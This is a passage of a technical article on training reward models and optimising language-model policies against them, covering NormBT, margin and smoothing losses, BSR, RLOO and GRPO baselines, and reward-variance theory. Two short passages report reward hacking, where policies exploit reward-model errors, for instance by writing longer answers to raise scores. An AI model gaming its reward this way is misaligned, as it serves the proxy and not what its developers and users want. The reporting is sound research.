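The reward model's last layer, the score head, computes the score $r=v^\top h+b$ from the vector $h$ that represents the response at its final token, where $v$ and $b$ are learned. For a pair with margin $m$, the gradient with respect to $v$ has length

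$$\|\nabla_v\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}}\|=\bigl(1-\sigma(m)\bigr)\,\|h_w-h_l\|,$$

which is the prediction error times the distance between the two representations. This equation is exact. The offset $b$ adds the same amount to both scores, so it receives no gradient at all.

The rest of the network, the backbone, is harder to treat. Its gradient depends on how a change in the backbone's parameters would move each of the two representations. *When Distance Distracts* assumes that these two sets of derivatives differ by at most $L$ times the distance between the representations. For the whole network, this gives

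$$\|\nabla_\phi\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}}\|\le\bigl(1-\sigma(m)\bigr)\,\|h_w-h_l\|\,\sqrt{1+L^2\|v\|^2}.$$

This upper bound rules out a large update from a very close pair but doesn't guarantee one from a distant pair. Its assumption can also fail, because a change in the backbone may affect two texts differently even if they have the same final representation. The gap between the exact result and the bound matters because the exact result covers only the score head, which has a few thousand of the model's billions of parameters.

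Measurements support the bound as a rough description. In Google's gemma-2b-it, the distance between a pair's representations correlated at 0.93 with the length of the full difference of score gradients. In Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the correlation rose from 0.68 at the start of training to 0.93 later. Among pairs with nearly the same prediction error, those with more distant representations still had longer gradients.

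Suppose a model misranks two pairs by 1, so both have a prediction error of 0.731. The first pair's representations are 0.5 apart and the second's are 5 apart. Their gradients at the score head have lengths 0.37 and 3.66. A third pair, also 5 apart but already ranked correctly by 2, would have a gradient of length 0.60, so it would influence the score head more than the first pair, which the model misranks.

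The effect on the predictions is even more uneven. A gradient step on the score head with learning rate $\eta$ changes a pair's own margin by $\eta$ times the prediction error times the squared distance, which is $0.18\eta$ for the close pair and $18.3\eta$ for the distant one, a hundredfold difference.

### NormBT

*When Distance Distracts* proposes NormBT, a correction that weights each pair's loss in inverse proportion to the pair's distance. One training step goes as follows.

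1. Run the network on both responses and keep their scores and final-token representations. Ordinary training computes these anyway.
2. Compute the distance $D=\|h_w-h_l\|$ for every pair in the batch.
3. Multiply each pair's Bradley–Terry loss by $\mu/(D+\epsilon)$, where $\mu$ is a running mean of past distances and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.
4. Treat this weight as a constant when differentiating. Otherwise the network could lower its loss simply by pushing the two representations apart.
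5. Update the running mean to $0.9\mu+0.1\hat\mu$, where $\hat\mu$ is the mean distance in the current batch.

If $\mu$ is 2.75, the mean of the two distances in the example, the close pair gets a weight of 5.5 and the distant pair gets 0.55. Both gradients at the score head then have length 2.01, which was also their average length before the correction. The method therefore shifts influence from the distant pair to the close one without changing the overall step size.

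Equalising the gradients reduces the difference between the two margin corrections from a hundredfold to tenfold. The same step now moves the close pair's margin by $1.0\eta$ and the distant pair's by $10\eta$. Equalising the corrections would require dividing by the squared distance.

The method uses the running mean $\mu$ because typical distances shift considerably as the backbone trains. With gemma-2b-it, removing it cut the average score on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with known better answers, to 67.8%, below the 72.3% from plain Bradley–Terry training. Part of this drop may come from a change in the effective learning rate. The experiments used stochastic gradient descent with momentum, in which multiplying the loss by a constant has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by it. Removing $\mu$ rescales the loss, and the paper describes a learning-rate search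 for its baselines but not for this run.

### Results with NormBT

The main tests cover two base models and two datasets of 80,000 pairs each. Unified-Feedback combines many open preference datasets, and Skywork-Reward-Preference is a smaller curated collection from which the developers removed overlaps with RewardBench. Each cell shows the accuracy in percent with the plain loss and then with NormBT:

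| Base model and data | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2b-it, Unified-Feedback | 95.25 → 95.81 | 40.35 → 39.80 | 77.97 → 77.97 | 75.41 → 80.71 | 72.25 → 73.57 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Unified-Feedback | 95.53 → 96.93 | 49.89 → 49.78 | 81.69 → 84.19 | 71.70 → 76.93 | 74.70 → 76.96 |
| gemma-2b-it, Skywork | 81.28 → 83.80 | 73.36 → 73.46 | 82.43 → 82.50 | 77.46 → 80.71 | 78.63 → 80.12 |
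| Llama-3.2-3B, Skywork | 86.03 → 83.80 | 78.29 → 78.73 | 89.86 → 88.78 | 67.05 → 74.60 | 80.31 → 81.48 |

(For the plain loss in the second row, the paper prints an average of 75.24, but the four category scores average 74.70.)

With NormBT, accuracy on Reasoning, which consists of code and mathematics, improves by 3 to 8 points in every setting. This fits the explanation, since Reasoning pairs have the shortest distances. When the gemma models trained with and without NormBT disagreed about a pair, NormBT's extra correct answers were concentrated among close pairs. The losses in other categories are smaller. After training on Skywork, Llama fell by 2.2 points on Chat and 1.1 on Safety, and Chat-Hard fell slightly in both Unified-Feedback settings. Some loss on distant pairs is expected because NormBT reduces their weight.

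In a repeat with five random seeds, using gemma-2b-it and 40,000 pairs, the reasoning score rose from 65.3% to 70.5%, a gain of 5.2 points with a standard error of 2.1. The gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The changes in the other three categories were too small to distinguish from chance.

One pair of trained models was also tested on harder benchmarks. On RewardBench-2, where the model usually picks the best of four responses and guessing scores about 25%, the average rose from 30.1% to 34.2%. Scores rose in all six categories, including from 23.8% to 31.9% in precise instruction following. On Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark designed to predict how well a reward model will train a policy, the gain was only half a point.

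*When Distance Distracts* also tests best-of-N selection, in which a reward model picks the best of N sampled answers. On 1,000 new prompts with up to 402 answers each, a larger "gold" reward model scored NormBT's selections higher than the baselines'. This test is closer to practical use than pair accuracy is. However, the gold model was trained on the full Unified-Feedback dataset, so it may share errors with the models it evaluates. The paper does not train a policy with reinforcement learning against the corrected reward model.

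### Margin terms

Other changes to the loss alter the prediction error and leave the distance alone. Many datasets contain quality ratings, so a developer can compute the gap $g$ between the two responses' ratings and use it in either of two ways:

$$-\log\sigma(m-g)\qquad\text{or}\qquad-g\,\log\sigma(m).$$

The first version, used for Llama 2, puts the margin inside the sigmoid, which keeps the loss high until the scores differ by more than $g$. The second multiplies the whole loss by $g$. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) compares the two. For a pair with a rating gap of 3 that the model already ranks correctly by 3, the ordinary loss is 0.05 and the weighted loss is 0.15. The margin loss is 0.69, the same as an untrained model's ordinary loss. If the model misranks the same pair by 3, the ordinary loss is 3.05, the weighted loss is 9.15 and the margin loss is 6.00. The weighted loss concentrates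 training on serious mistakes, while the margin loss also keeps widening the score difference on pairs the model has already learned.

A margin inside the sigmoid cannot compensate for a short distance. The prediction error can never exceed 1, so even a very large margin would raise the close pair's gradient only from 0.37 to 0.5, while the distant pair's gradient is 3.66 without any margin. A weight outside the sigmoid has no such limit, but it helps only if raters marked the subtle error as serious.

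*APLOT* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2025) computes a margin without ratings. The margin is larger for responses with similar representations and small score differences. The method compares every chosen response in a batch with every rejected one and solves an optimal-transport problem, which matches two collections of points at the lowest total cost. Most of these comparisons are between answers to different prompts, whose score differences have no clear meaning because the Bradley–Terry loss leaves each prompt's zero point undetermined. The margins may also be very small. In the paper's formulas, each of the $N$ chosen and $N$ rejected responses has a weight of $1/N$ and no cost exceeds 1, so a margin cannot exceed $1/N$. For a batch of 16, the limit is about 0.06, and a margin that small would hardly change the gradient unless the code rescales it.

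### Label smoothing and gradient clipping

Label smoothing replaces the target probability of 1 for the observed choice with $1-\alpha$, typically 0.9. The prediction error becomes $1-\alpha-\sigma(m)$. For a pair misranked by 1, it falls from 0.73 to 0.63, and for a pair ranked correctly by 1, from 0.27 to 0.17. Above a margin of $\log 9\approx2.2$, the gradient reverses and pulls the two scores back together. *When Distance Distracts* describes smoothing as a uniform reduction in the size of the gradient, which holds only up to that margin. Smoothing therefore prevents extreme margins, and it weakens the update by the smallest proportion for the pairs that the model gets most wrong.

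Gradient clipping shortens the gradient whenever its length exceeds a threshold. Training software normally clips the gradient of the whole batch, which shrinks every pair's contribution by the same factor, so clipping cannot correct the tenfold difference within a batch. It can only limit the gradient of batches in which distant pairs make it unusually long.

With gemma-2b-it and Unified-Feedback, the variants had these RewardBench scores, alone and combined with NormBT:

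| Training loss | Reasoning | Average | Reasoning with NormBT | Average with NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 75.41 | 72.25 | 80.71 | 73.57 |
| Margin inside the sigmoid | 72.98 | 71.23 | 77.02 | 72.30 |
| Rating gap as a weight | 78.09 | 72.53 | 80.83 | 73.36 |
| Label smoothing | 72.28 | 69.95 | 80.96 | 73.46 |
| Gradient clipping | 77.96 | 72.69 | – | – |

NormBT improves every loss it is added to in the experiments, but no combination has a better average than NormBT alone. Clipping alone achieves almost half of the gain on Reasoning, though a difference of 2.6 points could easily come from the choice of random seed.

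Other experiments contradict the poor result for label smoothing. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), smoothing raised the Reasoning score from 59.3% to 72.4% for Gemma 2B and from 53.0% to 74.6% for Gemma 2 2B. An inside margin lowered Gemma 2B's score by about a point and raised Gemma 2 2B's by almost 20. With a different version of the training data, the same margin lowered both scores. Gemma 2 2B's plain baseline also differed by more than 20 points between the two versions, so a weak baseline can produce an apparent gain larger than the real gain likely from any of these methods.

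### Batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization

In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) find that training with the Bradley–Terry loss makes the lengths of the representations vary widely. A score is the product of the representation and the head's weights, so an unusually long representation can produce an extreme score, especially for text unlike the training data.

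The paper's remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization (BSR), adds a penalty proportional to the square of the batch's total score. A pair with scores of 10 and −10 sums to zero, so it adds nothing to the penalty. The penalty pushes every score in the batch in the same direction by the same amount. The paper's derivative instead contains each response's individual score, which would restrain extreme scores more directly.

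The penalty still has a useful effect across many random batches. If $s$ is the average score of a pair's two responses, the expected square of a batch's mean score is

$$\mathbb{E}[s]^2+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(s)}{B}$$

for a batch of $B$ independent pairs. BSR therefore discourages pairs from drifting up or down as a whole, which the Bradley–Terry loss leaves entirely free. It does not limit margins directly or give close pairs more weight.

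The results show a trade-off. Hong and colleagues tested 8-billion-parameter reward models on RM-Bench, which varies the style of right and wrong answers. In its hard comparisons the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, and in its easy ones the right answer does. With the strongest penalty, accuracy on hard comparisons rose from 47.8% to 55.7%, but accuracy on easy ones fell from 88.4% to 81.9%, and the overall score stayed at about 70%. Hong and colleagues interpret the gain as better recognition of subtle differences. Less reliance on style explains both changes, and it also fits what happened when they trained a policy against the reward model. The policy's answers were 39% shorter than those of a policy trained with the plain reward model, and its length-corrected win rate rose from 8.4% to 9.0%. (The 7% increase in the paper's abstract is the relative change.)

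BSR has helped less elsewhere. *When Distance Distracts* reports that gemma-2b-it averaged 72.23% on RewardBench with BSR, almost the same as without it. *BaseReward* (2025), which studies reward models for images and text, tested a similar penalty at several strengths and left it out of the final training method.

### The losses on a common footing

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, trained DeBERTa-v3-base, a small text encoder, with several of these losses on the same 99,926 pairs. They used three random seeds and tested on 22,561 pairs with new prompts. The plain loss, NormBT and BSR all had a mean accuracy of 74.6%, while *APLOT*'s adaptive margin had 73.7%. Most of the test pairs came from general instruction data, so the average could hide a gain on code or mathematics. But these results are strong evidence against a general improvement from changing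 the loss.

They also softened the labels by an average of 0.04 under each loss. Accuracy never changed by more than 0.23 points, but with the plain loss and uniform softening, the average size of the margins fell by 17%. In this test, softening mostly changed the scale of the scores, which can matter because reward variance affects policy training.

### Subtle errors and near-ties

NormBT's extra weight on close pairs helps only if their labels are right. One RewardBench pair contains two programs for finding a number's largest prime factor, which differ by a single letter. One program checks whether each candidate factor is prime, while the other checks the original number and fails. The programs are close, but the label is reliable because the difference determines which one is correct. Two equally good replies that differ in one adjective may be just as close, but their label is little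 better than chance.

The distance $D$ alone cannot distinguish these cases. If a fraction $p$ of raters prefer the first response and the model predicts $q$, the average gradient at the score head has length $|p-q|D$ and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,D$, so $D$ cancels in the signal-to-noise ratio. Giving the close pair in the example a weight of 5.5 multiplies its signal by 5.5 and its label-noise variance by about 30. This is worthwhile if the model has missed a clear error, but if the pair is a true tie and the model already scores it as one, the extra weight only adds noise.

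*When Distance Distracts* acknowledges this risk. Its datasets are mostly curated or labelled by people, and the experiments excluded pairs with identical ratings, which removed many ties. The paper gives no results for data with many noisy near-duplicates, where its method should be weakest.

*Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) makes what looks like the opposite complaint. It studies problems where a program can calculate the quality of every solution. In one example, the model gives the correct preference a probability of 50% for a pair with a large quality gap and 8% for a pair with a negligible gap. The second pair has the larger prediction error, so it gets more weight in the gradient, although getting it right barely matters. The two complaints are compatible because distance in representation space and difference in quality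 are separate properties. The one-letter bug combines a short distance with a large difference in quality.

Choosing a sensible weight for close pairs therefore requires evidence from outside the reward model. For code and mathematics, a test suite or a known answer can confirm the label. For other tasks, graded judgements can help. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a loss that gives a weight of 1 to pairs in the same quality class, 3 to pairs in adjacent classes and 10 to pairs of a good and a bad response. If the two responses are paraphrases, the right target may be no preference. *reWordBench* (2025) trained reward models to give paraphrases similar scores, which also made their rankings more robust to other kinds of rewording.

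Discarding every unclear pair can harm the reward model. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), a reward model trained only on the strongest preferences quickly reached a loss near zero and learned surface patterns.

Before using NormBT on a new dataset, a developer could collect two new labels for each of 400 pairs from the closest tenth of the dataset. Two raters would agree on true ties about half the time, and the standard error of the measured agreement rate is at most 2.5 percentage points. If agreement is near 50%, the developer has reason to remove those pairs or cap their weights. If raters agree about as often as they do on the rest of the data, the close pairs probably contain real distinctions that the plain loss underweights.

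## Optimising a policy against the reward model

The Bradley–Terry loss trains a reward model on differences between scores, but reinforcement learning uses the scores themselves. Leaving out the KL penalty and the baseline, the policy-gradient estimate from one sampled response is

$$\hat g=r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

If the reward model happens to score everything 10 points too high, every estimate contains an extra $10\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. This extra term averages to zero, because the probabilities of all responses always sum to 1:

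$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\bigl[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\bigr]=\sum_y\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

But a batch contains only a few responses to each prompt, so the extra pushes do not cancel within it. They remain as noise.

Suppose a policy has a single parameter and two equally likely responses, A and B. The gradient of the log-probability is 1/2 for A and −1/2 for B. If the reward model scores A at 11 and B at 10, the gradient estimate (the score times the gradient of the log-probability) is 5.5 when the policy samples A and −5 when it samples B. The mean is 0.25, so training should make A slightly more likely. But the variance is 27.6, and half of the single-sample updates make A less likely. Averaging 441 samples would reduce the variance to the square of the mean. Subtracting the mean score of 10.5 leaves scores of 0.5 and −0.5, which make the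 estimate 0.25 for both responses.

The additive constant in the reward model's scores can differ from prompt to prompt, so the baseline has to depend on the prompt. A single shift for all scores, as in InstructGPT, can't correct for these differences.

### The best baseline

The mean score removes all the noise in this example only because the two responses are equally likely. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, repeat the classical derivation for the general case. Write $s$ for $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. The variance of the estimate is $\mathbb{E}[(r-b)^2\|s\|^2]$ minus the squared length of the true gradient, which does not depend on $b$. Setting the derivative with respect to $b$ to zero gives

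$$b^*(x)=\frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[r(x,y)\,\|s\|^2\bigr]}{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\|s\|^2\bigr]}.$$

The best baseline is an average of the scores, weighted towards responses with large gradients. If A has a probability of 0.9, its gradient is only 0.1, while B's is −0.9. The mean score is 10.9, but the best baseline is 10.1, close to the score of B, the rarer response. The gradient estimate is 0.01 for A and 0.81 for B with the mean as baseline, and 0.09 for both with the best baseline. *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Huang, Sheng and Zheng, 2025) shows that the same formula holds with a KL penalty if the penalised reward replaces $r$.

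Most training methods use an estimate of the plain mean instead, since measuring the gradient's length for every response is expensive.

### PPO, RLOO and GRPO

PPO's value model predicts the final reward from the prompt and the tokens written so far. The reward minus this prediction is the advantage, which replaces the score in the gradient. Subtracting a good value model's prediction removes the constant and also the part of the reward that was already predictable from those tokens. But *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) says that value models take a lot of computing resources, since they are typically as large as the policy, and are notoriously unstable to train.

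*S2T-RLHF* (2026) analyses what happens when the value model is poor. Without discounting, the variance of the advantage at token $t$ is

$$\mathrm{Var}(A_t)=\mathrm{Var}(R)+\mathrm{Var}(V_t)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(R,V_t).$$

Early in training the predictions $V_t$ barely correlate with the reward, so the advantage keeps nearly all of the reward's variance. A discount factor of 1 treats all token positions alike, so any difference in noise between them must come from the covariance, which is lower at the start of a response because the value model has less text to go on. The paper instead concludes that early tokens get the noisiest advantages because the discount factor is close to 1. The formula also doesn't capture the problem in the two-response example. A value model that is always 10 points too low leaves $\mathrm{Var}(A_t)$ unchanged but still makes the gradient extremely noisy, because the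 gradient's variance depends on the average of $A_t^2$.

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) needs no value model. It samples $K$ responses to each prompt, and the baseline for each response is the average score of the other $K-1$. This baseline doesn't depend on the response it applies to, so the gradient estimate stays correct on average. With two samples from the equally likely A and B, the estimate is 0.5 when the samples differ and 0 when they are the same. The mean is still 0.25, and the variance is 0.06, compared with 13.8 for two samples without a baseline.

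Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, subtracts the average of the whole group, including the response itself, and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}.$$

Including the response in its own baseline technically biases the gradient, but *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) points out that subtracting the group mean just rescales RLOO by $(K-1)/K$. For a group of eight, this factor is 0.875, and a slightly higher learning rate makes up for it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, likewise tells readers to expect RLOO to be slightly cleaner than GRPO but not different in kind. *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) proves that dividing RLOO's advantages by their standard deviation gives exactly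 GRPO's advantages, so this division is the only real difference between the two estimators.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with two responses per prompt, dividing by the standard deviation of the scores keeps only their ranking. Scores of 11 and 10 give advantages of 1 and −1, and so do scores of 11 and 10.999.

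For rewards of 0 or 1, the effect is mild. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) writes both gradients as a weight times the difference between the average gradient of the correct responses and that of the incorrect ones. If a fraction $p$ of the responses is correct, the weight is $p(1-p)$ for RLOO and $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for GRPO. As $p$ falls from 0.5 to 0.05, RLOO's weight shrinks by a factor of 5.3 and GRPO's by 2.3, so GRPO gives relatively more influence to prompts that the policy nearly always gets right or wrong.

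Reward-model scores are continuous, and the scores in a group can have any spread. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each score as a true value plus an error with variance $\tau^2$. If $\tau^2$ is 0.04 for two prompts whose true values have variances of 1 and 0.01, the second prompt contributes about 5% as much variance to the update as the first before scores are divided by their group's standard deviation. After the division, both contribute equally, although errors make up 4% of the first prompt's variance and 80% of the second's. *RAGEN-2* proves a related result, that the minimum error of a prompt's normalised gradient is inversely proportional to the prompt's reward variance.

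The same diversity paper tests this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a Bradley–Terry-style reward model. Removing the division raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 48.7% to 52.6%, and the creative-writing score on Arena-Hard from 61.1% to 68.1%. Two other versions of the reward, which also valued diversity, gained 5.3 and 3.5 points on AlpacaEval, though one of them lost about a point on creative writing. In mathematics with exact 0-or-1 rewards, the division made little difference. These results fit the explanation well, but removing the division also changes the size of the updates, so noise may not account for the whole gain.

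*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives an extreme case from recommender systems, where the reward is the fraction of people who named a recommended item. If one list in a group matches an item that 1 person in 40 named and the others match nothing, that list gets the same advantage as if everyone had named the item. One Llama-3.2-3B run with such rewards diverged after about 850 steps, with KL divergence rising from 0.6 to 47. A similar run on another model, with a separate correction for length, trained normally, and division by the group's standard deviation even helped, so near-ties can destabilise training but do not always make it fail.

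### Measurements of gradient noise

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems with automatically checked answers. They measured the gradient noise scale, a noise-to-signal ratio that allows fair comparison between methods whose gradients differ in size. One method they tested, ReMax, uses the score of the policy's most predictable response as its baseline.

| Method | Noise-to-signal ratio (×10⁴) | GSM8K | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench |
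|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.74 | 81.1 | 69.4 | 24.1 |
| RLOO | 1.67 | 83.9 | 70.6 | 23.8 |
| ReMax | 1.63 | 82.4 | 70.8 | 24.6 |
| GRPO | 1.43 | 85.6 | 70.2 | 23.1 |
| Gradient-weighted baseline | 1.34 | 85.9 | 71.8 | 25.7 |

All the ratios are above 10,000, so noise dominates any single sample with every baseline. The gradient-weighted baseline, which estimates $b^*$ from the other responses, has the lowest ratio and the best accuracy. Among the other methods, those with lower ratios score higher on GSM8K but not on OlympiadBench, where GRPO scores lowest. Subtracting the group mean only rescales RLOO's gradient, so GRPO's lower ratio must come from dividing by the group's standard deviation, from other implementation details or from chance. The division could plausibly help here because checked answers contain almost no scoring error for it to amplify.

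RLOO has a weakness of its own, which is that an average of three or seven scores is a noisy estimate of the mean. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Variance*, reduce this noise by moving each prompt's baseline part of the way towards the average for the whole batch. For $n$ prompts with $K$ responses each, the best fraction to move is

$$\lambda=\frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{v}{v+s},$$

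where $v$ is the average variance of the scores within a prompt divided by $K-1$, and $s$ is the variance of the true mean scores between prompts. The baseline moves further when the group is small or when prompts have similar means. Leaving each response out of its own baseline and its own $\lambda$ keeps the average gradient correct.

Zeng and colleagues measured gradient variances 11% to 67% lower than RLOO's in four training runs. The largest reduction is too big to come from a better baseline alone. If a response's score is unrelated to its gradient's length, RLOO's variance with $K$ responses is proportional to $1/(K-1)$, and using the exact mean score as the baseline would lower it to $1/K$, a reduction of half with two responses and a quarter with four. The rest of the measured reduction probably arises because the two runs train different policies, and a policy that has become more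 certain of its answers has lower gradient variance to begin with.

They also ran the comparison with an 8-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry reward model and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the policy. The win rate rose from 55.3% to 56.7% on the first version of Arena-Hard and from 20.2% to 23.4% on creative writing. A Bradley–Terry reward model's zero point can differ arbitrarily between prompts, and these differences increase $s$. The method then moves the baseline less and behaves more like ordinary RLOO, so it should help less when the differences are large.

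Noise can also end a run. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics with responses of up to 8,192 tokens. Runs with group-mean baselines learned for hundreds of steps before their gradients suddenly grew and accuracy collapsed. A response's gradient is a sum over its tokens, and a single final reward multiplies the whole sum, so longer responses accumulate more noise. Their method computes a separate weighted baseline for each token position. It approximates the squared length of a token's gradient by

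$$1-2\pi(y_t)+\sum_v\pi(v)^2,$$

where $\pi(y_t)$ is the probability of the chosen token and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The value is near zero for a token that the policy was almost certain to write, and computing it needs no extra backward pass.

Training stayed stable, and the best score on AIME 2025 was 30.3%, compared with 25.3% for GRPO and 24.4% for RLOO. Groups of 4 responses performed about as well as groups of 32 and used 66% fewer total tokens. Collapse may also come from a mismatch between the policy that generates the responses and the one being updated. Correcting for that mismatch made GRPO more stable on single-turn problems but not when the model used tools, which suggests that variance contributes separately.

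All of Huang's and Li's runs used rule-based rewards. A checked answer usually scores 0 or 1, which keeps the mean score within 1 of zero. Reward-model scores have no such limit, so an inaccurate baseline can do more harm.

### When a reward model separates responses too little

A baseline cannot help if the scores of likely responses barely differ. In the two-response example, the average gradient is the gap between the scores divided by 4. A reward model that scores A at 0.81 and B at 0.80 ranks them as accurately as one that scores them at 1 and 0, but the gradient it produces is a hundred times smaller. Its scores could still span their whole range if it gave −1 to gibberish that the policy never writes, but the gradient would remain small.

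Razin and colleagues make this precise for language models by proving that learning time grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the initial reward variance. Their proof starts from an earlier result that low reward variance forces the gradient to be small. A small gradient could still grow quickly once training starts, so they also show that the higher derivatives of the objective are small. The gradient therefore stays small near the initial policy.

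The theorem covers any policy that generates text token by token through a softmax, and it limits how fast both the reward model's score and the true reward can grow. It assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps. The bound also depends on the length of the responses, the KL coefficient and how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters. It is a lower bound on time, so high variance does not guarantee fast learning.

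Two further theorems use a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each response. The first shows that a policy can improve arbitrarily slowly under a reward model that ranks every response correctly, but quickly under one that ranks almost all of them wrongly, because the inaccurate model scores one good response much higher than the rest. The second shows that which of two reward models works better can depend on the starting policy, since the same scores can separate the likely responses of one policy but not those of another.

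For the main experiment, Razin and colleagues used a strong reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five reward models on its preferences, varying the share of prompts whose training pairs came from the policy itself. A sixth ranked every pair as ArmoRM did, but with much smaller gaps between the scores. They put all the scores on the same scale, then trained Pythia-2.8B with RLOO against each of the six models and against ArmoRM directly.

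| Source of the reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's own pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, small gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward (ArmoRM) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

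The perfect ranker with small gaps raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs, even training on the true reward was slower than training on one of the learned models. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.40 with accuracy averaged over both sets of responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

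These correlations come from six reward models, one of which was built to have high accuracy and low variance. Among the five ordinary models, reward variance rises in the same order as accuracy on the policy's own responses, so we cannot tell from those five which of the two mattered. The main support for the theorem comes from the artificial model and the true reward. Accuracy also mattered more as training went on. In longer runs with a learned reward, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell as the policy exploited the reward model's mistakes.

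A second experiment trained several policies of up to 3 billion parameters, using four public reward models of up to 8 billion. The best reward model varied with the policy. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in its own score, but those gains did not carry over to the true reward because its accuracy was low. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also found that a higher RewardBench score did not always lead to a better policy, in runs with reward models of up to 72 billion parameters, and attributes this mainly to reward hacking. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, for instance, the policy raised its scores by writing longer answers.

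GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards, which enlarges small gaps and could offset low reward variance. The theorem does not cover the resulting update, because it no longer follows the gradient of the expected reward. The division works well if the small gaps are accurate, as they are for the artificial perfect ranker, but with an ordinary reward model, errors make up a larger share of small gaps than of large ones.

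Other methods change which responses the policy learns from. With 0-or-1 rewards, a group of all-correct or all-incorrect responses gives no gradient. Moradi Kalarde, Toroghi and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training*, found that more than 28% of the MATH training questions took Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct at least eight attempts to solve. They give such questions more samples and give fewer to questions that already have both right and wrong answers. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO*, instead draw early training responses from a smaller model of the same family, whose solutions vary more. More varied responses would also help with a learned reward, but only if the reward model can tell them apart.

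### Preference variance in DPO

Guo and colleagues prove the corresponding cube-root bound for DPO by splitting response pairs at a threshold $c$. Pairs whose predicted preference is within $c$ of one half contribute at most a constant times $c$, and by Chebyshev's inequality, at most a fraction $\mathrm{PVar}/c^2$ of pairs fall outside that range. Setting $c$ proportional to $\mathrm{PVar}^{1/3}$ balances the two parts.

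A pair whose predicted preference probability is near one half contributes little only if both labels occur about equally often, so that their opposing updates cancel. Real labels tend to favour one response, so the bound fails at the start of training.

A second theorem is meant to justify selecting prompts with an external reward model, by adding an error term to the preference variance. The error term includes twice the largest disagreement, over all responses, between the policy's implicit reward and the external score. Preference variance never exceeds 0.25, so the bound is uninformative if the disagreement reaches 0.125 on even one response. The implicit rewards are all zero at the start of training, so any external score beyond ±0.125 makes the bound uninformative then. The case for selecting prompts this way is therefore almost entirely empirical.

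Training on the top 10% of UltraFeedback prompts gave better results than training on the full dataset, both on AlpacaEval 2.0 and on Arena-Hard (30.3% to 28.8%). But the experiment didn't test a random 10%. The full run may simply have trained for too long, since its best checkpoint came after about 64% of the data. Guo and colleagues evaluated that run only every 2,000 steps, so its first checkpoint came after 64,000 pairs, roughly five times as many as the selected run used in total.

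Their other experiments do include random selection, with half of the prompts and labels from a reward model. The length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 were:

| Policy and dataset | Highest preference variance | Random half | Lowest preference variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 36.2% | 34.9% | 34.8% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, Chatbot Arena | 36.2% | 33.6% | 32.9% |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 31.2% | 31.0% | 30.1% |
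| Mistral-7B, Chatbot Arena | 32.5% | 29.1% | 28.2% |

Selection beats a random half in every row, by 0.2 to 3.4 points. It also beats a simpler rule that picks prompts with the largest gap between any two scores. Guo and colleagues write that this advantage is larger with a small, less reliable reward model, but in their results it was usually largest with the middle-sized one.

### Spread without an offset

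Low gradient noise and high reward variance are compatible because a baseline shifts the scores without changing the differences between them. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, makes the same point in a footnote: subtracting a baseline lowers the variance of the gradient and leaves the variance of the rewards as it was. If gradient length is unrelated to reward, the average squared length of a one-sample estimate is

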